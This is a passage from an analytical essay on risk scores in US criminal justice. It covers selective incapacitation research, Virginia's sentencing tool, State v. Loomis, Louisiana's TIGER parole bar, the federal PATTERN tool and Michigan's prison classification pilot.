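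On this basis, the researchers estimated that California could cut robbery by 15% while holding 5% fewer robbers, by lengthening terms for the high-rate group and shortening them for other robbers. Getting the same reduction by lengthening every robber's term would have required 25% more prisoners. The results for Texas were much weaker. A 10% cut in robbery there would have required 30% more prisoners, because Texan inmates reported far fewer crimes.

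Visher, in *The Rand Inmate Survey*, cites a bolder estimate from the same report, that selective incapacitation could cut California's robbery rate by 20% without increasing the number of prisoners. Some state legislators introduced bills in 1982 and 1983 to put the policy into practice. Visher reanalyzed the men's original answers and found that the scale put only 46% of convicted robbers and burglars in the right group of three. Of those it rated high-rate, 45% were among the most active quarter of offenders, so more than half of the people serving longer terms under the policy would have received them by mistake. In Michigan, at least a quarter of the men rated high-rate reported no crimes of the relevant kind.

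The average crime rates were also too high. Many answers were ambiguous, and Greenwood had used the highest reading of each. A few extreme answers pulled the averages up further. Of the 80 Californian robbers the scale classified as high-rate, a quarter reported more than 36 robberies a year, but another quarter reported fewer than 2.5.

Visher expected the scale to do even worse on new defendants, because the researchers had built and tested it on the same men. *Predicting the Career Criminal*, a later law review article, noted that no large replication had confirmed the theory. The scale is also hard to use in practice, because most of the seven facts came from what inmates told researchers, and a defendant who knows that admitting to heroin use will lengthen his sentence has a strong incentive to deny it.

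The scale was much better at finding people who committed few crimes. Visher found that 93% of the men it classified as low-rate reported fewer than six robberies or burglaries a year. She suggested that such tools might help decide who should not go to prison, and Virginia built one for roughly that purpose.

### Virginia's tool for nonviolent offenders

In 1994 Virginia abolished parole, required people to serve at least 85% of their sentences, and lengthened sentences for violent crimes. Violent offenders would need more prison beds, so legislators set a goal of diverting 25% of nonviolent offenders from jail or prison. The state's new sentencing commission built a risk assessment tool to choose whom to divert, and courts statewide began using it in July 2002.

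The commission studied 1,500 nonviolent offenders to see which facts predicted a new felony conviction within three years of returning to the community. The tool's factors were the type of offense, any additional offenses, sex, age, employment, marital status, recent arrests or confinement, earlier felony convictions and earlier adult incarcerations. Being under 30 added 13 points, four more than having five or more earlier incarcerations. The commission removed employment and marital status when it revised the tool in 2013.

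A court uses the tool only for someone convicted of a drug, larceny or fraud offense who has no violent convictions and for whom the state's sentencing guidelines already recommend jail or prison. If the score is below the cut-off, a box labeled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment" is ticked on the front sheet. The alternative is probation or, for someone who would otherwise go to prison, perhaps a shorter term in jail. If the score is above the cut-off, the guidelines apply as before. The tool can therefore add a milder option but never a harsher one, and the judge may ignore the recommendation.

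The commission set the cut-off score to select the lowest-risk quarter because the legislature had asked for a quarter. That figure was based on the need for prison beds, and nobody had to compare the harm of prison with the harm of the crimes it might prevent. The worksheet would be little help to a judge who wanted to make that comparison, because it ranks defendants but gives no probability of reconviction. According to Stevenson and Doleac, 12% to 16% of nonviolent offenders sentenced in the year to June 2001 had a new felony conviction within three years, although some of them spent part of that time locked up.

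### What judges did with the recommendation

People who score one point below the cut-off are much like people who score one point above it, except that only those below get the recommendation. Any sudden difference in sentences at the cut-off is therefore probably due to the recommendation. Stevenson and Doleac found that people just below the cut-off were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated and received sentences about 23% shorter. But judges followed the recommendation in only 44% of the cases where the tool made one.

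To find the tool's overall effect, the researchers compared how sentences changed after 2002 for people who were and were not eligible for it. Among eligible people, neither incarceration nor the average sentence fell. Sentences became about 7% shorter for the fifth of defendants with the lowest predicted scores and about 10% longer for the fifth with the highest. Judges seem to have read an empty box as a warning, although the tool could only recommend leniency and an empty box officially meant nothing.

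Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that this exchange prevented crime, a benefit that might have made it worthwhile. Their main estimate was a rise of about one percentage point in new felony convictions. Judges also appeared to use the scores less over time. In the version published five years later (Stevenson and Doleac 2024), they again found no detectable gain in public safety and no reduction in incarceration.

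Virginia's separate tool for sex offenders, by contrast, could only recommend harsher treatment, by raising the top of the guideline range by 50%, 100% or 300%. People just above the lowest of its three cut-offs received sentences about 34% longer than people just below it. Yet after courts adopted the tool, the average sentence for rape fell by about 24%. Several judges told the researchers that this may be because a judge who releases someone who then attacks again may face public fury, but can cite a low score to defend the decision. If they are right, part of the confinement norm for sex offenders came from judges' fear of blame, and the score reduced that fear.

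Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* describes a more favorable study, led by Yi-Jen Ho, of over 50,000 drug, fraud and larceny convictions in Virginia. The university calls the tool AI, though Stevenson and Doleac describe it as a worksheet that a probation officer or prosecutor fills in. Ho found that the tool's recommendations made low-risk people more likely to avoid incarceration (by 16% for drug crimes, 11% for fraud and 6% for larceny) and shortened their jail terms by nearly a month on average. This is compatible with Stevenson and Doleac's finding of no overall reduction, because Ho's figures describe the people the tool recommended for leniency, while theirs also include those who received longer sentences because they had no recommendation.

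Ho also found that judges refused the recommended alternatives more often when the defendant was Black. Black offenders were 6% less likely to get probation than similar white offenders and served about a month longer on average. Stevenson and Doleac found no change in the racial gap statewide, though their data could not rule out a moderate increase. The gap grew in the courts that relied most on the tool. This was partly because Black defendants had higher scores, which reflected factors such as earlier incarceration and unemployment, and partly because judges sentenced them more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Removing unemployment from the worksheet can narrow the difference in scores, but it does not stop judges from trusting a low score less when the defendant is Black.

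### Why youth counts both ways

Young people are more likely than older people to commit further crimes, so youth raises a risk score. Courts have traditionally given young offenders shorter sentences for the same crime, because they regard immature and impulsive people as less to blame. Youth is therefore a reason for a longer sentence if the purpose is incapacitation and for a shorter one if the purpose is to punish in proportion to blame, and more accurate predictions would not show which purpose should prevail.

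Virginia's judges mostly kept to the tradition of leniency towards the young. Stevenson and Doleac found that, relative to older defendants, the tool made defendants under 23 about 4 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated and their sentences about 12% longer. If judges had followed every recommendation, these relative increases would have been 15 percentage points and 53%. In the 2024 version, they add that following every recommendation would have reduced incarceration overall, so judges' leniency towards the young disadvantaged older people with low scores, many of whom went to jail despite a recommendation for diversion.

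This suggests another way to read the New York research that estimated how much crime judges could prevent by following an algorithm. A judge who releases a 19-year-old with a high risk score may know that he is likely to offend again but think he deserves another chance. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that earlier studies counted many such decisions as errors of prediction. If accuracy is measured by reconviction, mercy towards the young is counted as poor judgment, and developers who train a model to correct it will remove a part of sentencing practice that many people would want to keep. Someone who cares only about preventing crime could fairly reply that a burglary is no easier on the victim when the burglar is 19.

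### *State v. Loomis*

The leading American case on scores at sentencing concerned a less transparent tool than Virginia's. Wisconsin prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting, which he always denied. He pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. Prosecutors kept the right to tell the sentencing judge about the shooting. The judge also received a report with scores from COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment tool, which rated Loomis a high risk for violent crime.

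Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in New York, describes the case in an essay in The New York Review of Books. The sentencing judge told Loomis that the tools suggested he was "extremely high risk to reoffend" and gave him six years in prison. Nobody can tell how much of the sentence was due to the score, because the judge had also heard about the shooting and Loomis's earlier record.

Loomis appealed, arguing that he could not challenge a score without knowing how it was calculated. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, treats the formula as a trade secret. In 2016 the Supreme Court of Wisconsin upheld the sentence, reasoning that Loomis could still review and dispute the scores themselves. The court allowed judges to use a forecast whose formula neither they nor the defendant have seen, but it ruled that a score must not be the deciding factor in a sentence and that any report that includes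 one must warn the judge about its weaknesses.

Rakoff thinks the court's reasoning makes no sense, and he is surely right about this. A defendant in Virginia can check whether the official added up his points correctly and can argue that his age should not count against him, whereas Loomis could say only that the result was wrong. The secret method may not even be much more accurate. Stevenson and Doleac cite research in which tools using only two facts about a defendant predicted as well as COMPAS, which has access to 136.

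### Punishment for crimes not committed

Rakoff's deeper objection is that when a judge adds time to a sentence because of a forecast, the defendant receives "enhanced punishment for crimes he hasn't committed". This objection would apply even if the formula were published and accurate. Suppose two men commit the same theft and deserve a year each. If one serves three years because of his score, the extra two years are punishment for thefts he may never commit.

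Defenders can answer that legislatures have approved the practice. Since 1984 a federal statute has required judges to consider the need to protect the public from further crimes by the defendant, and the sentence still cannot exceed the legal maximum for the crime he committed. They can also say that judges have always made forecasts. Greenwood and Abrahamse argued that the courts of their day already predicted risk by less explicit and less accurate methods, and so mistakenly gave heavier sentences to even more low-rate offenders. Rakoff concedes some of this. He calls judges' own forecasts "educated guesswork at best" and reports that Katherine Forrest, a former federal judge who wrote a book criticizing the algorithms, does not know whether the predictions she made on the bench were right.

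The argument from accuracy is a good answer to someone who prefers a judge's hunch to a score, but not to Rakoff, who is troubled by both. With better forecasts, fewer harmless people would serve extra time, but those who would have reoffended would still serve time for crimes they had not yet committed. The forecasts are also only modestly accurate. Rakoff cites studies that put the error rate of tools like COMPAS at 30% to 40%, mostly because the tools predict crimes that never happen. When Stevenson and Doleac built their own model from Virginia's data, under ideal conditions, it explained less than 3% of the variation in reoffending. It could still sort many people into higher-risk and lower-risk groups, but they were unsure how much a judge who had already read the file would learn from this.

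The legal scholar Norval Morris proposed a compromise in which what an offender deserves sets the limits of a sentence, and predictions can affect it only within those limits. One version would allow forecasts to shorten sentences but never to lengthen them. Virginia's tool for nonviolent offenders was meant to work this way, and its results show how hard the rule is to keep. If judges start to see the shorter sentence as normal for safe people, the ordinary sentence becomes the one for dangerous people, and judges may feel free to increase it.

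### What one more year prevents

Even if selective incapacitation is acceptable in principle, its benefit depends on how much crime an extra year in prison prevents. Rakoff points to numerous studies showing that most adolescents who commit crimes stop as they mature, so the amount depends heavily on the prisoner's age during that year. Prison may also make him more likely to offend after release, which would offset some of the crime prevented.

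The table compares one extra year served at 22 with one served at 45. All the numbers are illustrative. They are based on the assumptions that the man would commit two crimes a year at 22 and 0.2 at 45, that his offending would keep falling after release, and that the extra year would increase his crimes over the following five years by 10%.

| Illustrative number of crimes | Extra year at 22 | Extra year at 45 |
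|---|---|---|
| Prevented during the extra year | 2.0 | 0.20 |
| Otherwise expected in the five years after release | 6.0 | 0.60 |
| Added after release by a 10% rise | 0.6 | 0.06 |
| Net number prevented | 1.4 | 0.14 |

With these numbers, preventing one crime takes about nine months of prison at age 22 but more than seven years at 45. If H is the harm of one crime and D is the harm of a year's confinement, the extra year is worthwhile at 22 if D is less than 1.4H, but at 45 only if D is less than 0.14H. At either age, the extra year would cause more crime than it prevented if it raised later offending by more than a third.

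If a judge sentences a man of 22 to 24 years instead of 23, the extra year confines him at 45, when men tend to commit fewer crimes than they do at 22. His high score may correctly predict what he would do if free over the next few years, but it is little guide to what he would do at 45. The argument for selective incapacitation is therefore stronger for holding young men for a few years than for holding them for decades, and courts have traditionally considered the young least to blame.

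The calculation leaves out two effects that Greenwood and Abrahamse wanted researchers to test. If prison only interrupts a criminal career, the extra year may delay the man's crimes without preventing them. If he sells drugs, someone else may start selling in his place. Either effect would reduce the benefit at both ages, though deterrence could increase it.

### Whether prison makes people more likely to reoffend

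*Compounding Injustice*, an undergraduate thesis at Princeton (Laufer, 2019), reviews research on whether prison increases later offending and finds mixed results. Nagin and colleagues concluded in 2009 that imprisonment either had no effect on crime or tended to increase it slightly. In Michigan, Harding and colleagues compared people whose cases went by chance to stricter or more lenient judges, and found in 2017 that a prison sentence raised the chance of a later return to prison by 18% to 19%. But a return to prison does not always mean a new crime. In another study in the review, most later imprisonment was for violating conditions such as those of parole.

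The evidence from Virginia also conflicts. According to Tulane University, about 14% of low-risk people reoffended when the judge accepted the recommended alternative, compared with 25.71% when the judge incarcerated them. Ho takes this as evidence that following the tool reduces reoffending. But judges chose whom to incarcerate, and they may have known about warning signs that the score left out, such as a threat made in court. Stevenson and Doleac largely avoid this problem by comparing people just above and just below the cut-off. They found that incarceration reduced new convictions over up to seven years from sentencing. That period includes the time people spent locked up, so incarceration may still have made some people more likely to reoffend after release, but not by enough to outweigh the crimes it prevented while they were inside.

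The best evidence indicates that incarcerating borderline nonviolent offenders in Virginia prevented some crime, but it does not show that longer sentences would prevent much more. It compares probation with fairly short terms, so it does not measure the effect of a tenth or twentieth year in prison. People released after life sentences reoffend at unusually low rates, but they are also old, and parole boards may have chosen the safest prisoners to release.

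### How one sentence raises the next score

Prison raises a person's risk score whether or not it changes his behavior. Virginia's tool and the PSA add points for earlier incarceration, and the RAND scale added one point for spending most of the past two years locked up. A man imprisoned because of a high score will therefore have a higher score the next time he is convicted. Some tools will also add points if he loses his job.

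Laufer tried to measure how much a longer sentence adds to a person's later sentences. He collected records of people convicted in Philadelphia's main trial court in 2011, when judges there did not use algorithms to set sentences. He worked out what each person's PSA scores would have been, then compared people with similar scores, records and offenses who had received different sentences. Among 6,215 defendants, each extra day of the original sentence was associated with 0.129 more days of new prison sentences by two years after the earliest release date. For an extra year, that comes to about 47 days.

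Judges might have given longer sentences to people who were more dangerous in ways the records did not show. To reduce this problem, Laufer repeated the analysis on 1,473 people convicted of a single count of the same drug-dealing offense, and the figure fell to 0.094 days. He acknowledges that judges may still have seen information he could not, such as juvenile records. His model also explained less than 1% of the variation in later sentences, and the association weakened when he followed people for longer. The results suggest a feedback effect but do not establish that longer sentences cause later ones.

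The thesis also models repeated sentencing with a generalized version of Pólya's urn, a standard example in probability theory. In the simplest version, the urn starts with one red ball and one white ball. Each ball drawn at random is put back along with another of the same color. If the first draw is red, the chance of red on the next draw rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and after a second red it rises to 3/4. Two urns that start identical can end up with very different mixtures because of luck in the first few draws. If red stands for a prison sentence, two men who start with the same record can end up with very different records because one got a strict judge at 19 and the other got a lenient one.

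A developer who checked the score against later convictions might never notice this feedback. People who have served several prison terms are convicted more often, so removing earlier incarceration from the formula could make the tool less accurate. The check would not distinguish between people who were dangerous from the start, people whom prison made more dangerous, and people whom the police and probation officers watched more closely after release. Longer confinement may be justified for the first group, but for the other two, the effects of earlier punishment would become a reason for more. Most people eventually stop offending as they age, which weakens the feedback, so the harm is likely to be greatest for those who first go to prison young.

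## Louisiana's parole score

Parole lets a prisoner serve the last part of a sentence in the community under supervision. A parole board normally decides who gets it, after a hearing where the prisoner can show what he has done since his trial. In 2024 Louisiana ended that chance for prisoners whom a risk assessment tool called TIGER did not rate as low risk. ProPublica's *An algorithm deemed this nearly blind 70-year-old prisoner a ‘moderate risk’* (2025), an investigation with the New Orleans newsroom Verite News, made the change widely known. Seven national experts told the reporters that no other state used risk scores to rule out large numbers of prisoners automatically.

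### A tool for deciding who needed help

TIGER stands for Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry. Louisiana's corrections department and researchers at Louisiana State University (LSU) developed it about a decade ago with a $1.75 million federal grant. They wanted to find the prisoners most likely to reoffend and give them the most help. Keith Nordyke, one of its creators, told ProPublica that prisons would flood these people with addiction counseling, therapy and job training. The federal Bureau of Justice Assistance, which lists the grant, describes an initiative for people at "medium to high risk" of reoffending, the same risk groups that Louisiana now bars from parole.

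Mistakes do little harm when a score only guides rehabilitation. If TIGER overrates a man's risk, he may sit through classes he doesn't need. An official choosing the cut-off for such a program can reasonably set it low to avoid missing people who need help. But the same cut-off may be far too low for denying release, because overrating a man's risk can then keep him in prison for years longer.

TIGER did help some prisoners get out. LSU's *Justice Reinvestment* (2021) says that the state's previous tool used 13 questions, was 62% accurate and rated most prisoners as medium risk. Ed Shihadeh, the sociologist who created TIGER with Nordyke, said that as a result almost nobody got out. TIGER drew on 15 years of records covering more than 100,000 released people, and it put most prisoners towards the low-risk end. Andrew Hundley, who had been sentenced to life without parole for a murder he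 committed at 15, was one of those who benefited. He had a low score at his parole hearing in 2016, two years before the state adopted TIGER for parole decisions generally, and he now runs an organization that helps other former prisoners.

LSU partly credits TIGER for a fall of almost a quarter in the prison population between 2017 and 2021. This probably overstates its effect, since a package of laws in 2017 also made many more prisoners eligible for release. Still, the university had good reason to present TIGER as a way to reduce imprisonment.

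### How the score became a bar

Governor Jeff Landry, who had campaigned against early release, signed Act 11 on 5 March 2024. The Louisiana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 5* (2024), which became the act, shows what changed. The old law already included a low-risk rating in a list of conditions, and a prisoner who met them all needed only two votes from a three-member panel. Other prisoners needed all three votes, so a low score made parole easier to get but was not required.

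Act 11 turned the list into a set of requirements for parole itself. A panel must now vote unanimously, and the prisoner must also meet five conditions:

- He has committed no major disciplinary offense in the 36 months before he becomes eligible, up from 12 months.
- He has completed 100 hours of pre-release programming, if his prison offers it.
- He has completed treatment for substance abuse, if he needs it.
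- He has completed a literacy, basic education or job skills program, or earned a high school equivalency certificate.
- A validated risk assessment instrument, approved by the head of the corrections department, has rated him low risk.

The statute does not name TIGER or define low risk, so the department could apparently approve another tool or change the cut-off without new legislation.

Officials cancel the hearings of moderate-risk prisoners because the law forbids the panel to grant them parole. ProPublica reports that officials canceled at least 70 hearings between 1 August and 13 December 2024 because of risk scores. About 13,000 people, nearly half the state's prisoners, had moderate or high ratings, although some were not eligible for parole anyway.

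Legislators tightened several other rules in the same session. According to the Louisiana Legislature's *Résumé Digest, Act 6 (HB 9)* (2024), people who commit crimes on or after 1 August 2024 cannot get parole, with a few exceptions. *House Bill No. 10* (2024) rewrote the rules for good-behavior credits. The TIGER condition therefore matters mainly for people already in prison when the laws changed. It will affect fewer people each year, because most newer prisoners cannot get parole whatever their score.

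### What a prisoner can change

Researchers divide the factors behind a risk score into static ones, which do not change, and dynamic ones, which change on their own or through an intervention (Congressional Research Service, *Risk and Needs Assessment*, 2015). Age at first arrest is static, while a drug addiction is dynamic.

The factors ProPublica lists for TIGER include a person's crimes, work history, age at first arrest, marijuana convictions and earlier parole revocations. A prisoner cannot change any of these while in prison, and the reporters found that the tool does not count anything he does there to rehabilitate himself. Bad conduct in prison may still worsen his score, since they partly attribute one man's moderate rating to write-ups for contraband.

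Four of the statute's five conditions reward effort, but a prisoner can meet all four and still fail because of facts that were fixed before he entered prison. A defender could fairly reply that the score is meant to predict, and that finishing a course may be weak evidence of how a man will behave after release. That supports the design of the tool, but it fits poorly with the statute's emphasis on effort.

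Some of those facts also reflect earlier decisions about whom to punish. The economist Megan Stevenson told ProPublica that Black and white people use illegal drugs at similar rates, but police arrest Black people for it more often because they patrol Black neighborhoods more heavily. Many states have since legalized marijuana. A conviction for possessing it may still predict another return to prison, but a tool that counts it applies a norm about drugs that many people abandoned long ago.

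### Calvin Alexander and Alonzo Allen

Calvin Alexander was 70, nearly blind and in a wheelchair when he lost his chance of parole. He had served more than half of a 20-year sentence for drug offenses. He had taken anger management classes, learned a trade and enrolled in drug treatment, and his disciplinary record was clean. The parole board was due to hear his case in September 2024, and his daughter had prepared a room for him. Two months before the hearing, prison officials wrote to tell him that TIGER had rated him a moderate risk, so he was no longer eligible.

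An old parole violation counted heavily against Alexander. After a 1994 conviction for drug possession, he had violated his parole by drinking and staying out after curfew. He told ProPublica that officials said he could do nothing to change his score. He had about five years left to serve, and his family feared he would die first.

Louisiana releases some very sick prisoners, but Alexander's condition probably would not qualify. The Lens' *Louisiana DOC could grant earlier release to terminally ill people* (2026) describes a rule limited to prisoners who are incapacitated or expected to die within 60 days. The state released ten people under this rule in 2025. By early April 2026, a House committee had approved a bill to extend the 60-day limit to 120 days.

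The TIGER condition uses only the chance that Alexander will reoffend. If the purpose of holding him is incapacitation, the cut-off formula D/H also requires weighing the harm of spending what may be the rest of his life in prison (D) against the harm he would be likely to do (H). If D is larger than H, the cut-off is above 1, and even certainty that he would reoffend would not justify keeping him in prison. Someone who thinks drug dealing does great damage may put H much higher, and someone who thinks he deserved all 20 years will not use the formula at all. Neither would need a risk score to defend their view, but the statute bases his exclusion on one.

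Alonzo Allen's case shows what a hearing could add. He had the same TIGER rating as Alexander and a similar record, including two parole revocations, and was serving 40 years for drug offenses and carrying a gun. His contraband included a pencil sharpener and $2 worth of sugar. When the board heard his case in 2021, his warden praised his work on his addictions and said he kept taking classes after they no longer earned him time off. A board member asked whether TIGER might be wrong about him, and Allen said it was. The board voted unanimously to release him. Nearly four years later, he was sober, working full time as a truck driver and complying with the terms of his parole.

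One success doesn't prove that Allen's score was wrong, because many people with a moderate chance of reoffending do not reoffend. The reporters may have chosen him because his story ended well. But the board had information about him that the score lacked, and it could not use that information under the present law.

### What 80% accuracy would mean

LSU says TIGER is at least 80% accurate but does not explain how it measured this. Suppose it means that the tool correctly classifies 80% of the people who would return to prison and 80% of those who would not. LSU also reports that about 42% of released people in Louisiana return within five years, which we can round to 40%.

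Among 1,000 prisoners, 400 would then return to prison and 600 would not. The tool would rate 320 of the 400 and 120 of the 600 as moderate or high risk. All 440 would be barred from parole, though 120 of them, or 27%, would have stayed out of prison. Those 120 would lose their hearings because they resembled others who came back. The tool would also rate 80 people who later returned as low risk, though the board could still refuse them parole.

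The true numbers could be better or worse, and some of the 400 may have returned only for breaking a parole condition. A score this accurate would be useful evidence for a board, and three former members told ProPublica they did not object to using it as one factor among many. Tony Marabella, a former judge who served on the board until 2024, said he would not reject someone just for being a moderate risk. He cared more about what the person had accomplished in prison.

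### The state's defense

State Senator Patrick McMath, who wrote the bill, said that unrealistic applications were delaying the cases of prisoners who most deserved release. The parole board's reports do not support this claim, since the board heard 40% fewer cases in 2023 than in 2016. Sheryl Ranatza, who chairs the board, said the reforms would improve public safety. The corrections department declined to be interviewed.

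A better argument than McMath's is that a fixed rule at least treats people with the same score alike. Before 2024, some board members refused everyone with a moderate or high score, while others, like Marabella, did not. But Louisiana's rule is fixed in only one direction. A TIGER score can block release, while a low score gets a prisoner no more than a hearing, where a single member can still refuse parole. Tyrone Charles, who had served three decades of a 50-year sentence for armed robbery, went before the board in July 2025 and was denied because of one vote. By contrast, Virginia's tool for nonviolent offenders could recommend only leniency.

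Landry complained that people released early "come back into the system again and again." According to state figures cited in ProPublica's January 2026 follow-up, 22.2% of people released on parole returned within five years, compared with 40.3% of those who served their full sentences. The gap suggests that Louisiana's board had been choosing fairly well without an automatic bar. It does not prove that parole prevents crime, because boards try to choose safer people.

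The same follow-up found that the board paroled 185 people in Landry's first two years, down from 858 in the two years before. Hearings fell from 1,785 to 714, and the share that ended in parole fell from about 48% to 26%. At the earlier rate, the board would have paroled about 343 people, so the drop in hearings explains most of the decline. The TIGER condition is only one reason hearings fell. Prisoners also needed a longer clean record, and the board's director, Francis Abbott, pointed out that many of the easier cases had already left under the 2017 laws. Landry had by then appointed five of the board's seven members.

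Abbott also said that the 2024 laws "reflect the will of the citizens of Louisiana." That argument deserves weight, because Landry campaigned on the issue and won. Voters may decide that prisoners should serve the sentences judges gave them. Applying that decision to people already in prison is harder to defend, because judges and defendants had often assumed that parole would shorten the time served.

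### Legal doubts and later changes

The main legal objection is that the policy may violate the US Constitution's ban on ex post facto laws, which include laws that increase the punishment for a crime after someone has committed it. Sonja Starr, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told ProPublica that tying parole to a score prisoners cannot lower appears to do this, because the law has traditionally treated the chance of parole as part of the sentence.

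Earlier decisions of the federal appeals court that covers Louisiana are mixed on whether states can apply stricter release rules to people already convicted. Clarke, in *Fifth Circuit Holds Louisiana Commutation Changes Not Ex Post Facto*, reports that in 2013 the court let the state deny hearings to prisoners who wanted their sentences shortened, and make them wait longer to reapply. Clarke's *Change in Texas Parole Law May Be Ex Post Facto Violation* describes a case in which the court held that Texas may have violated the ban on retroactive punishment. The state had required a two-thirds vote of the whole parole board for a man convicted when a majority of a panel was enough. Neither case involved a risk score.

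Legislators have since made parole harder to get. *House Bill No. 208* (2025) extended the 36-month clean record to other groups, including prisoners aged 60 or over who have served at least ten years. It did not change the low-risk condition, which remains in *RS 15:574.2*, the parole statute, as amended in 2025. Louisiana still rewards effort in other ways. *New Louisiana law allows incarcerated people to get time off* (Bell, 2026) reports on a law that shortens sentences for prisoners who earn an associate's degree.

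### The federal alternative

The federal government also uses risk scores to decide who leaves prison early, but under a different rule. After Congress passed the First Step Act in 2018, the Justice Department introduced PATTERN, the Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs. It rates federal prisoners as minimum, low, medium or high risk.

Under the Act, eligible prisoners earn ten days of credit for every 30 days they spend in approved programs or activities. Those who keep a minimum or low risk rating over two assessments earn 15. They can use the credits to move sooner to a halfway house or home confinement, or to begin supervised release up to a year early. Medium-risk and high-risk prisoners also earn credits but generally cannot use them until their rating falls or a warden approves a petition. Convictions for many serious offenses make a prisoner ineligible.

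PATTERN counts disciplinary offenses and completed programs as well as static facts such as criminal history, so a prisoner can improve his score to some extent. Staff reassess him regularly.

The contrast with Louisiana is easy to overstate, because a medium-risk federal prisoner may also stay in prison while a low-risk one goes home. Part of the difference is that the First Step Act gave most federal prisoners a new way to get out early, while Louisiana removed an existing one. Congress had abolished parole for federal crimes committed after late 1987. A prediction that someone has a 40% chance of reoffending, for example, could be used in either system, or to decide who gets drug treatment first, as TIGER's creators intended. Making the prediction more accurate would not settle which of these uses is right.

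If Louisiana had copied the federal credits but kept TIGER, Alexander would not have benefited much. He could have earned time off with his classes, but nothing he learned in them would have lowered his score enough to let him use it. He could still have asked the warden for an exception.

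## Solitary confinement and prison classification software

Parole scores such as Louisiana's help determine when a prisoner is released. Until then, staff decide how strictly to confine him, and some prisons are beginning to use software for that too.

### How prisons assign security levels

Security classification sorts prisoners into levels of supervision. California bases it on assessed risk of misconduct and other factors, such as the risk of escape (California Legislative Analyst's Office, 2019). Classification affects the state's budget as well as prisoners' daily lives, because secure housing and guards are scarce.

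Staff have to estimate how a new prisoner will behave, but later they can use his actual conduct in custody. *Jail Classification System Evaluation* (2016), a review of the jails in Santa Clara County, California, notes that the vast majority of inmates behave well, so regular reviews should lower the custody level of those who do and raise it for those who do not. It calls this a "just deserts" philosophy rather than a predictive one. If a prison adopts a model built only to predict violence, finishing a course will earn a prisoner no credit unless it helps predict violence, even if staff had always treated it as a reason to lower his level.

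Michigan has four levels for its general prison population, numbered I, II, IV and V. According to FOX 2 Detroit's *Michigan prisons using AI to determine inmate potential for violence*, prisoners at Level I have the most freedom of movement and prepare for release. Prisoners at Level V have the least freedom of movement and are closely supervised, and their programs focus on preventing violence.

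### How a prisoner comes to be isolated

Segregation is the level above Level V, and a prisoner there is held in a cell apart from the general population. Michigan guarantees most people in segregation only an hour of exercise outside the cell on five days a week, so segregation can easily meet the 22-hour definition of solitary confinement. The Michigan Department of Corrections' *Segregation Standards* (2019) sets out three ways a prisoner can be placed in segregation.

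Punitive segregation is a fixed term for a serious rule violation. An administrative law judge orders it after a hearing, and staff may not extend it. Temporary segregation holds someone while staff investigate an incident or arrange a hearing or transfer, normally for up to seven business days, though the policy lists exceptions. Administrative segregation is for people whom officials consider too dangerous or disruptive for the general population, or too likely to escape. One very broad ground for it is that the prisoner "demonstrates an inability to be managed with general population privileges."

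In Michigan, a judge decides whether the facts alleged to support administrative segregation are true, and a committee appointed by the warden decides whether they justify isolation. If a judge has already found the prisoner guilty of the most serious class of misconduct, the committee needs no second hearing. A prisoner can therefore serve his punishment for a fight and then stay in isolation for administrative reasons. *Solitary* (2020), a campaign report by Citizens for Prison Reform, says the state set no limit on how long administrative isolation could last. People who had once stayed in segregation for years more often cycled between it and security Levels IV and V instead.

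The *Michigan Administrative Code* describes classification as "not a punitive or disciplinary sanction" and requires placing each prisoner at the least restrictive level consistent with safety and the prisoner's needs. It lists segregation as one of those levels.

Michigan Public (2021) reported the campaign's count of 3,211 people in solitary confinement. As of June 2020, 835 people were in administrative segregation, 319 in temporary segregation and 130 in punitive segregation. The campaign also counted 980 people in Level V, which the state calls general population, because it defined solitary confinement as 20 or more hours a day in a cell, even with a cellmate. The department disputed that definition. Of the 1,284 people in the three kinds of segregation, about nine in ten were there for reasons other than serving a punishment.

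According to *Rethinking Restrictive Housing*, a report from the Vera Institute of Justice, a reform organization, prisons originally used isolation for people who committed violence inside. It then became a common response to minor violations and a way of managing difficult populations. A model trained on those placements would learn a much broader norm than most defenders of isolation have in mind.

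Prisons can narrow their norms for solitary confinement without software. In *Director's Office Memorandum 2022-25* (Washington, 2021), the director of Michigan's corrections department told three prisons to get approval from senior officials before placing anyone in administrative segregation.

### Michigan's pilot with Recidiviz

On 29 October 2026 the Michigan Department of Corrections announced a new classification system, which it plans to test at selected men's prisons from 1 December. *New Prisoner Classification System Announced By MDOC* (Mathews, 2026) reprints the statement. The department expects the system to predict a prisoner's risk of future violence about 30% more accurately. The system will also use real-time data for continuing reviews, while the present one collects data on a schedule. Recidiviz, a nonprofit that works with criminal justice agencies in 19 states, helped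 develop it. *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior* (Cartwright, 2026) reported on the pilot on 2 November, before it had begun.

Some coverage, such as iXBT's Russian technology report *Мичиган запускает ИИ-алгоритм для сортировки заключённых по уровню опасности*, says the system will sort people into five levels, but the department's statement lists four. The confusion may come from the Michigan Department of Corrections' older policy, *Prisoner Placement and Transfer* (2017), which also counted "Secure Level I." Press reports also call the tool artificial intelligence. Cartwright points out that the announcement does not, though Recidiviz says its wider platform uses AI.

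The announcement mentions only the four general-population levels and does not say that the tool will assign anyone to solitary confinement. Since Michigan's rules treat segregation as the most restrictive classification, the department should say whether the tool's output will reach the committees that decide on segregation. Cartwright lists other things the department has not explained, including which facts the tool will use, whether staff can override it and how the state will check for bias.

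Recidiviz's general product pages suggest what the software could do, though Michigan's version may differ. *Dynamic Classification* describes a system that can prompt a review when someone's behavior changes, without waiting for the annual reassessment. The system also finds people who may qualify for a lower level and records each time staff depart from the score. *Restrictive Housing* describes a separate product that tracks people already in isolation and flags those whose reviews are due or overdue. The company says that staff make all the decisions and that stays routinely exceed policy limits when staff track the dates by hand. If stays do run over for that reason, the product could shorten isolation considerably without making predictions about people.

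The pilot has a real problem to address. CBS News reports that assaults on Michigan prison employees rose from 299 in 2024 to 355 in 2025, and assaults on prisoners rose from 481 to 527. The officers' union says the state has too often held dangerous people at security levels not designed for them. Better classification could protect staff and prisoners from those people, and could also move people who pose little danger to lower levels.

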